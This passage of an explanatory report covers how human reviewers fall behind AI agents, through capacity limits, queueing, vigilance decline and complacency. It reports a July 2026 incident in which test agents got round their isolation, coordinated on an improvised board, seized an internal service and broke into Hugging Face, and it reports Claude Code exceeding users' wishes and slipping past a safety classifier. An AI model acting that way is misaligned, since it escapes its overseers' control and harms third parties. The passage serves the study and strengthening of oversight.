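This makes little difference for most checking. Someone who reviews a risk score or a change to payment code is thinking deliberately, and Sauerbrei called the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". The exceptions are jobs in which the monitor is in physical contact with the process and gets cues that a developer looking for a missing safeguard does not. A pilot with her hands on the controls may begin to correct a lurch before she could describe it, and a mechanic may hear that an engine is running roughly without knowing how he can tell.

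### What expertise adds

Experts can judge more than their bit rate suggests because they group information into larger chunks. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players positions from real games for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, though later studies found that a small one remains. In the real positions, the master recognised familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one item, so he could place more pieces without memorising more items than the beginner.

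Mathematicians do something similar with definitions. Xie and Alanwar cite an analysis of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checkable mathematics. As definitions build on earlier ones, the text with every term written out grows exponentially, while the text on the page stays roughly the same length. A reader who knows the terms can follow in one line what would otherwise take pages.

Experts also know better what to expect. If events really occur with probabilities $P$ and a person expects probabilities $\hat{P}$, Lynn and colleagues write the average information the person perceives as

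$$S(P,\hat{P}) = S(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,\hat{P})$$

The first term is the entropy of the events. The second is the extra surprise caused by mistaken expectations, which is never negative. For example, if a warning light comes on in half of all runs, seeing it lit carries one bit for an operator who knows this, but four bits for a newcomer who expects it once in 16 runs. Training can reduce only the second term, at best to zero. Lynn and colleagues estimated from reaction times that 10 percent of their participants had exact expectations and 21 percent had completely disordered ones.

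This kind of expertise works only for patterns people have had a chance to learn. Bainbridge's operator may know every usual arrangement of her valves, but if the controller responds to a combination of readings that no human operator has ever used, her expertise helps her little, just as a chess master's helps little with a randomly arranged board.

Grouping also hides detail. A developer who sees a change labelled as a cleanup of the payment code may take it for a routine edit and skip the line that deletes the safeguard. An agent may also change what a function does but keep its familiar name. The developer can read the chunk line by line to check it, but then she loses the time that grouping saved.

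Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a lot because the speakers share a language, a history and a situation. Two developers who built the shop together can settle a problem in a few words. An agent can summarise its work just as briefly, but the developer cannot assume that its words mean what they would mean coming from her colleague.

### From bits to the time for one judgement

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second can't be compared directly with the trillions of operations a second that a processor performs, because it measures the result of human thought, while an operation is one small step of a machine's internal arithmetic. The figure counts only choices that affect a task and leaves out the brain activity that produced them. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the brain performs at most about $10^{17}$ operations a second,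 which would make a person look faster than most computers. Machines look slower when their results are counted in bits. For example, AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, performs hundreds of millions of arithmetic operations on each image to arrive at about 10 bits.

Machines still far outperform people in many tasks when both are measured the same way. Zheng and Meister note that programs may play against people in StarCraft tournaments only if the programs are limited to a rate of actions that a person can sustain.

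Bits per second are a poor measure of reviewing in any case. If one change in 100 is faulty, a perfectly accurate verdict of "good" or "faulty" carries 0.08 bits on average, like the test results earlier. A rate of 10 bits per second would therefore imply that the developer can deliver more than 100 verdicts every second. She cannot, because nearly all the work is in reaching the verdict, which bits per second do not measure.

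Comparing times is fairer. The review time, $c$, is how long a person needs to check one action or decision, including reading it, recalling the context and judging it. A monitor can compare $c$ with the time between the system's decisions, or with the time left before harm occurs.

Even simple judgements take a second or so. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, people labelled small photographs by clicking one of ten words. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) gives typical times of one to two seconds, and finding and clicking the right word plausibly took about one second of that. A choice among ten labels conveys at most 3.3 bits, so people conveyed roughly 2 to 3 bits a second.

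Most checks take far longer than the quickest decisions. At 28 to 45 characters a second, a judge needs between 67 and 107 seconds to read a 3,000-character summary of a court case, before beginning to weigh it. A developer who wants to know whether later code depended on a deleted safeguard may need a whole afternoon. Review time can therefore vary about ten-thousandfold between decisions, while estimates of human information rates differ only about tenfold, so what a monitor has to judge matters much more than how quickly she thinks. If each check takes two minutes, she can complete at most 240 in an eight-hour day without breaks.

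## When machine output exceeds what people can review

Whether 240 checks a day are enough depends on how many actions the system takes a day and how long each action can wait to be checked. A simple model with a few quantities shows how much of the output a person can check and how late those checks will come.

### Coverage

Let $n$ be the number of actions a system takes per hour, $c$ the review cost in minutes, and $R$ the number of minutes per hour that people spend reviewing. Checking everything would take $n \times c$ minutes in every hour. Coverage, $k$, is the share of actions that a person reviews in time, and at best it equals

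$$k = \min\left(1, \frac{R}{n \times c}\right)$$

The "min" is there because nobody can review more than all of the actions. If the catch rate is $d$, people catch a share $k \times d$ of the faults in time.

Suppose the developer now supervises ten agents instead of four. Each takes 120 actions an hour, such as editing a file or running a command. She spends 30 seconds on each review and never takes a break, so

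$$k = \frac{60}{1{,}200 \times 0.5} = 0.10$$

If AI agents take 1,200 actions an hour and a reviewer can check 120, her backlog grows by 1,080 an hour. At the end of an eight-hour day, 8,640 actions are waiting, which would take her another nine working days to clear. If one action in 100 is faulty and she recognises 80 percent of the faults she looks at, the agents take 12 faulty actions an hour and she catches about one.

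A more careful reviewer would hardly help, because even if she caught every fault in the work she checked, she would find only 10 percent of the total. Nine more reviewers would bring coverage to 100 percent, but the company would be paying one person to watch each agent.

She could also skim every action herself, which leaves three seconds for each. At the reading speed of 28 to 45 characters a second given earlier, she could read 84 to 135 characters in that time, or two or three lines of code. Careful review of a tenth of the actions catches 8 percent of the faults, so skimming all of them is better if she recognises more than 8 percent of faults at a glance. She probably would if the typical fault were an email to the wrong customer, but she would almost never spot the deleted safeguard, because it looks like a routine edit.

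The formula assumes that she picks actions without knowing which are likely to be faulty. If some warning sign helped her choose, and the tenth of actions she reviewed contained half of the faults, she would catch 40 percent of all faults instead of 8. The amount of review a system needs therefore depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's. At the ten agents' pace, the first system would need four reviewers and the second would need three.

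Counting actions also hides how much text each one may contain. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so a person reads about 7 to 11 tokens a second and can't keep up with a model that writes faster, even without stopping to evaluate the text. If ten agents each wrote 50 tokens a second without pausing, the company would need between 44 and 71 people just to read the output once. Fewer would be needed when agents pause, for instance while tests run, but more would be needed to cover readers' own breaks.

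### Waiting for a review

Reviewers who can keep up on average may still be late, because work doesn't arrive evenly. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for one reviewer who takes actions in the order they arrive. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of actions that arrive per hour and $\mu$ the average number she can review per hour. If actions arrive at random, review times vary at random (in the particular way known as exponential), and $\lambda$ is smaller than $\mu$, the average time from an action's arrival to the end of its review is

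$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

With 30-second reviews, $\mu$ is 120. The same assumptions give the share of actions that take longer than any time $t$, which is $e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$.

| Actions per hour | Load on the reviewer | Average time to finish a review | Share taking over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | less than 0.01% |
| 96 | 80% | 2.5 minutes | 2% |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes | 14% |
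| 114 | 95% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 118.8 | 99% | 50 minutes | 82% |

When the reviewer's load rises from 90 to 99 percent, she handles only 10 percent more work, but the average time to get an action reviewed rises tenfold. A queue forms when several actions arrive together. She can shorten it only in her spare time, and at 99 percent load she has almost none. She also can't get ahead during quiet minutes, because she can't review an action before the agent has taken it.

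In real queues, agents' actions probably come in bursts, which makes waits longer, and a reviewer can take urgent cases first, which shortens the wait for those cases. But waits rise in a similar way near full load in any queue with irregular arrivals. If a manager keeps reviewers busy all day, many of their reviews will therefore come late. A single agent that takes 120 actions an hour is enough to bring this reviewer to 100 percent load, where the formula gives no finite wait.

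### Meeting the deadline

A monitor notices a fault only when she reaches it in the queue, so $W$ takes the place of $t_{\text{notice}}$ in the earlier inequality for a real-time check:

$$W + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{intervene}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

If a change to the payment code goes live after 20 minutes, and the developer needs nine minutes to diagnose a fault and one to undo it, she has ten minutes left for the queue and the review. At 90 percent load, the queue and review take five minutes on average, but 14 percent of changes take more than ten. She will be too late for those, however good her judgement is.

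Diagnosis also takes time away from reviewing. In the nine minutes she spends diagnosing one fault, she misses 18 reviews. The ten agents take 180 more actions in that time, some of which may build on the faulty one.

Once a system produces more than the reviewer can check, the order in which she works matters a great deal. If she takes the ten agents' actions in order of arrival, by the end of the first hour she is looking at actions that are 54 minutes old. If each action has to be reviewed within ten minutes, every review after about the eleventh minute comes too late, and the share of actions she reviews in time falls towards zero, although she is working as hard as before. To keep reviewing 10 percent of actions in time, she has to skip the old ones and look at new ones.

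The company can instead make agents wait for approval. Someone then looks at every action before it happens, but the ten agents together can take only 120 actions an hour instead of 1,200. This gives managers a reason to ask for quicker or fewer approvals.

### Several agents at once

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of overload "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The volume of activity grows with the number of agents. Reid and colleagues expect overloaded reviewers to scrutinise less as well as fall behind, because they come to over-trust the output and tire of repeated requests. In terms of the model, adding agents lowers both $d$ and $k$, so the share of faults caught falls faster than coverage alone would suggest.

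More agents can also raise $c$. When agents hand work to one another, their planning and discussion are spread out, and Reid and colleagues point out that no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. Suppose one agent changes the refund rules because a second agent, which had relied on a third agent's summary of an email, told it that the finance team had approved the change. A reviewer can read the edit in 30 seconds, but to judge it she has to trace the claim back to the email. The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs that could exchange messages, and 100 agents form 4,950.

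Saturation may go unnoticed for a long time because reviewers can keep approving at a steady rate after they have stopped checking properly. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and track signs of strain, such as how long cases have waited for approval, how long reviewers spend on each one and how many planted errors they find. If the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers. The waiting-time formula suggests that the limit should be well below 100 percent of a reviewer's capacity.

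### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, acted far too quickly for anyone to check its actions one by one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician installing new trading software had missed one of eight servers. Old code on that server could no longer tell when it had completed a customer's order, so it kept trading. The company settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings.

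In about 45 minutes, Knight's faulty system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. One person spending 30 seconds on each trade could have checked 90 in that time. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

However, the problem was visible without checking each trade. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. They could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring tool made this harder because it sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.

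Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the losses from growing, even if nobody understood their cause, but the company had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

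Knight also had an earlier warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. At 30 seconds each, one person could have read them all in under 50 minutes, well before the market opened at 9:30.

Knight's failure is therefore only partly an example of the capacity problem. Once trading began, people could not review the system's actions or diagnose the problem in time. Before then, a second technician could have checked the installation, but Knight had not assigned anyone to do so. The SEC thought such a check could have prevented the whole episode. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it, which a computer could have done continuously.

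### Code review at a software company

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before the changes are added to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, as AI took over most of the writing. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

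The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
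| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The pull requests had also become larger, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61. Both $n$ and, very likely, $c$ had gone up.

As volume tripled, the number of pull requests that a person looked at rose about 2.4 times, though their share fell. The number with a written comment rose only about 1.7 times, little more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing to criticise, but it would be surprising if most had, given that commented reviews per reviewer stayed flat as volume grew.

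A person can read far more than three a month. The reviewers were also developers under pressure to double their own output, so $R$ was probably small because they had little time left for reviewing. The formula doesn't distinguish a shortage of time from a shortage of mental capacity, but a company can fix a shortage of time by giving reviewers less other work.

It is less clear whether the thinner review did any damage. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The AI reviewers and tests may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human reviews may never have caught very much. He and colleagues caution that their measures would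 miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and such problems can take longer than two weeks to appear.

For the same author, month and size of change, AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer than others to get from first human review to completion. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. The two analyses differ on rounds, but both suggest that a piece of AI-written code takes somewhat more effort to review.

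The company was unusual in having unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. Late in the period, it also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review coverage was deliberate.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site for sharing code. About 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI got a review from someone other than their author, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 percent. This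 group's rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can explain at most part of the low rate.

Volume is only part of the reason AI-assisted work goes unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most pull requests made jointly by people and AI without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their work with AI approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A team that was only short of time would presumably have saved its attention for those contributors' work, so some of these reviewers probably trusted the AI too much.

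Many organisations still keep their agents within limits that people can manage. A survey of 86 deployed systems, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites, found that 68 percent run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. At 30 seconds a step, reviewing ten steps takes five minutes. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents small tasks, so they could leave the agents alone and check the result afterwards. The capacity problem is mild in these cases because people have kept $n$ low, but this gets harder as agents take on longer jobs.

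### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages on a shared board. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated with a staff member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by the end of 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

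In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages to the board. A person reading one every 30 seconds could have read about 30 percent of them. Over the whole period of about five days, the board received an average of nearly 600 messages and files an hour. At the same reading speed, one reviewer on duty at all times, with people working in shifts, would have covered about 20 percent. Five reviewers on duty around the clock could, in theory, have kept up.

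In practice nobody was reading the board, because the people responsible for responding to incidents at OpenAI did not know how significant it was. OpenAI, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), gives the following dates:

- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about earlier activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board, and decided that they did not need to stop the test.
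- On 5 July, a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, the agents began the activity that led to the break-in, which took place from 11 to 13 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected.
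- On 19 July, OpenAI received another alert, and on 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI therefore did not connect its agents with the attack until 12 days after the activity started and a week after the break-in ended. Message volume can explain only part of this delay. The two early alerts had led people to look in the right place, as the growing account at Knight did, but the people who looked did not recognise what they saw. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

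Hugging Face was quicker to detect its intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) put the detection "earlier this week", so it came within about five days of the start of the intrusion, and the company credited its own AI tools with much of the work. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack consisted of some 17,600 actions, most of which failed. At 30 seconds each, one person would need more than 18 working days to read through them, most of it on failed attempts. Hugging Face told Fortune that such agents sharply increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

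The investigators faced the same difficulty after the attack had ended. Reading the messages alone would have taken one person about 73 working days at 30 seconds each, and many made little sense out of context. There were also about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Redwood Research and METR describe these agents as often unreliable, say that some errors went unnoticed for a while, and expect that others remain. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without the agents.

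## What long watching and repeated approval do to error detection

Experiments since the 1940s show that a reviewer's catch rate, $d$, changes with how long she has been watching, how rare faults are and how well the system has behaved so far. Assuming a fixed rate, such as the 80 percent used for the developer with ten agents, is convenient, but in some conditions the rate falls so low that her review hardly works as a check.

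### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals as a watch went on. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the task Mackworth devised. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or only once in every 100 movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a 30-minute break.

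Detection fell after the first half-hour. Shalev calls the drop drastic, but the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 percent, followed by a more gradual decline over the rest of the two hours. A drop of that size could lead to the loss of a ship, but it would only reduce the developer's catch rate from 80 percent to a little over 70, so long watching alone is a modest part of her problem.

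The break restored performance completely. In another version, participants received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Mackworth also told some participants to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft would enter a danger zone, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, classify the telephone call as an interruption, so the ringing may have helped more than the encouragement did.

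### Where the decline appears

Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals. With stationary signals, such as a flash of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The loss was larger with moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. By his own criteria, none of the studies was really acceptable. Most experimenters had given participants little practice, and few had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began.

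Harder tasks do not always produce a steeper decline. In one experiment that the National Academies describe, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. It is therefore hard to predict from these experiments how quickly someone supervising several agents would get worse.

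The clock results may also not apply to code review at all. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections decline when a signal appears briefly and vanishes, but not when it stays in view. A skipped step is gone in a second, whereas a change to the payment code stays on the developer's screen until she deals with it. Mackworth's participants were more like someone watching a live feed of agents' actions scroll past.

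### Missing a fault and hesitating to report one

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from everything else, or may be as good at it as ever but want to be surer before reporting one. Researchers can use signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, to separate these explanations by counting false alarms as well as correct detections.

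Suppose every change gives the developer some degree of suspicion, which the theory treats as a number. For sound changes, the numbers form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty changes, the curve has the same width but a higher average, $s$. This is her sensitivity, which psychologists usually write as $d'$. She reports a fault whenever her suspicion exceeds a threshold, $t$. Her catch rate, $d$, and her false-alarm rate, $f$, are then

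$$d = \Phi(s-t), \qquad f = \Phi(-t)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

Say that in the morning she catches 84 percent of faults and wrongly queries 16 percent of sound changes. By late afternoon she catches only 69 percent. Her false alarms help to show what has happened:

| | Faults caught | Sound changes queried | Calculated $s$ | Calculated $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
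| Morning | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Afternoon, if she is more reluctant to report | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Afternoon, if she discriminates less well | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Afternoon, if she approves 18% of changes without looking | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 1.1 |

A manager might overcome her reluctance by making it clear that nobody will blame her for a needless query, but that would not improve poorer discrimination. The last row can mislead researchers because the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity even though she is as discerning as ever when she looks. Klein and Feltmate point out that such lapses of attention are hard to distinguish from a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity.

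### What declines, and why

Since researchers first applied signal detection theory to vigilance, they have disagreed about whether people miss more signals over a long watch because they get worse at telling signals from noise (lower sensitivity) or because they need more evidence before reporting one (a higher threshold). In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that thresholds rose, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. By the late 1970s most of the evidence favoured thresholds. Then in 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had declined in the vast majority of them, with an average effect of roughly 0.71 standard deviations.

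Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this decline comes from how sensitivity is calculated. In many modern tasks, people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. If their threshold then rises, they detect fewer signals but their false alarms can hardly decrease, so their calculated sensitivity falls. To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. For some participants, they added lures, the names of animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures, the threshold still rose over time but sensitivity did not fall.

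Klein and Feltmate think it would go too far to reject the loss of sensitivity altogether. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe newer studies that compare early and late performance in finer detail. One found higher thresholds for reporting a signal, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention, but later studies found robust evidence only for the changes in thresholds and lapses. The safest reading is that people on a long watch become more reluctant to report a signal and sometimes stop paying attention, and that they may or may not also become worse at telling signals from noise.

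The cause is also unsettled. The traditional view, as Grier (2003) describes it, was that vigilance tasks are tedious but undemanding, so watchers have too little to do and their arousal sinks. Resource theories hold that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. An employer would give monitors more to do under the traditional view and less under a resource theory. People detect fewer signals, and their detection declines more steeply, when the harmless events between signals come faster. This favours the resource theories, because boredom alone would not obviously have that effect. But Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover every case, and they find some truth in each.

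### Rare faults

Some of the decline may come from people learning how rare signals are. Experimenters usually begin with a short practice run in which signals are much more frequent than in the watch. Participants may therefore start by expecting too many signals, and raise their threshold for reporting one as they discover their mistake. Klein and Feltmate report that an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this account.

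Even without a long watch, people who search images for a target, as baggage screeners do, miss a larger share of targets when targets are uncommon, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun observed something similar in a vigilance task in 1969. Every two seconds they showed people a row of six disks, and asked them to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2 to 36 percent. When larger disks were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they had become less ready to report one.

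A careful reviewer would do the same if she wanted to make as few mistakes as possible. Let $p$ be the share of changes that are faulty, $C_m$ the cost of missing a fault and $C_f$ the cost of querying a sound change. The threshold that keeps her total costs lowest is

$$t = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{s}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_f}{C_m}\right)$$

If her sensitivity is 2 and she counts both kinds of mistake equally, she should behave like this:

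| Share of changes that are faulty | Best threshold | Faults missed | Sound changes queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

When one change in 100 is faulty, the reviewer checks 10,000 changes, misses 90 of the 100 faults and queries about 5 sound changes. If she had kept the threshold that suits a 50 percent fault rate, she would have missed only 16 faults but queried about 1,570 sound changes. She misses more faults with the new threshold even though she is neither tired nor careless, but she makes about 95 mistakes in total instead of about 1,586.

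This policy is absurd for payment code because it treats a missed fault and a needless query as equally bad. If missing a fault is 99 times as bad, the two ratios in the formula cancel and the best threshold returns to 1.0. Missing a bug that charges thousands of customers twice may well be that bad. But a needless query disrupts the developer's work at once, because the agent stops and she has to investigate, while she may never hear about a fault she missed. Her experience therefore pushes her threshold towards the wrong value.

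A reviewer's expectations can also help her catch errors. In several studies that the National Academies cite, people who had trained with frequent signals detected more of them even when signals became rare. This is one reason to plant errors for reviewers to find.

### Checking less because the system is usually right

People show automation complacency when they check a system less because it has usually been right. A complacent monitor may be wide awake and working hard on something else, and she may still have the skill to find the fault at once if she looked.

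Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A reliable system would get less of that attention because checking it rarely turns up a fault. Suppose one action in 100 is faulty, each review takes 30 seconds and the developer recognises 80 percent of the faults she looks at. She then spends about an hour reviewing for every fault she catches. If the agents improve until one action in 1,000 is faulty, she spends more than ten hours per catch, while her other work still produces results every hour. Unless the rarer faults have become much more serious, she has good reason to check less.

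Complacency becomes a problem when she trusts the system more than its record justifies. If an agent has made 500 correct changes to the shop's product pages, she has reason to skim the next one. Those changes are very little evidence of how it will handle refunds, but a request to approve a refund may look almost identical to a request to approve a page change. Conditions can also change without the monitor noticing, as when one of Knight Capital's eight servers kept running old code.

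Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Zerilli and colleagues reported much the same of over-reliance. This is probably because people learn from ordinary experience that checking is unnecessary. If one action in 100 is faulty, a developer who approves every action without looking is right 99 times in 100, and she may not find out about the time she was wrong.

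### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve commands before it runs them, which can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. In "auto mode", it instead passes actions to a classifier built on a language model, which blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes on the same dangerous commands.

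Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. If they had blocked those at the same rate as the rest, they would have blocked about 17, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

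Testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The developer with ten agents catches 8 percent of faults by careful sampling. Skimming everything would catch more than that at the early rate, but less at the later one. The prompts stayed on screen until the testers answered, so Broadbent's rule about lasting signals would not have predicted this decline. Complacency and a growing expectation that every prompt is safe are more likely causes.

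However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these percentages compare different people. If mainly the fastest clickers reached 50 prompts, some of the difference was there from the start. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. Without these rates, signal detection theory cannot show whether the testers failed to recognise the danger, hesitated to object or never read the prompt. It also cannot show how much of the classifier's advantage came from better discrimination and how much from a lower threshold for blocking.

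Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some evidence on false alarms from an earlier version of the classifier, which blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions that Claude Code had taken for Anthropic's own staff. But it let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

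The testers worked in a practice environment where they had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without interruption, the default for most individual and team subscribers. But even if the catch rate of 13.6 percent tripled outside the test, people would still approve most dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier would have let 11 percent through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

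Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use, among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also used a language model to grade the harm.

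Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The figure doesn't establish this, because if one command in 100 is dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 99 percent. Anthropic adds that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object to some requests. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a routine command, and a user may reject a safe plan because she would rather do the job differently.

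People's settings are better evidence that they do not want to review every command. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have switched permission checks off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

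## Why a neural network's decision cannot be followed step by step

Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time needs something to check a decision against. When a coding agent deletes the safeguard against double charging, the developer can see the deletion, but she may also want to know what led to it. If people had written the agent's rules, she could trace the decision back through them. With a neural network, she would have to trace arithmetic instead, which is practical only if the network is tiny.

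### A network small enough to trace

A neural network consists of units, each of which combines several numbers into one. The network below has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are either off (0) or on (1). Two inner units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, feed an output, $y$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The "max" turns any negative result into zero. There are only four possible cases:

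| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
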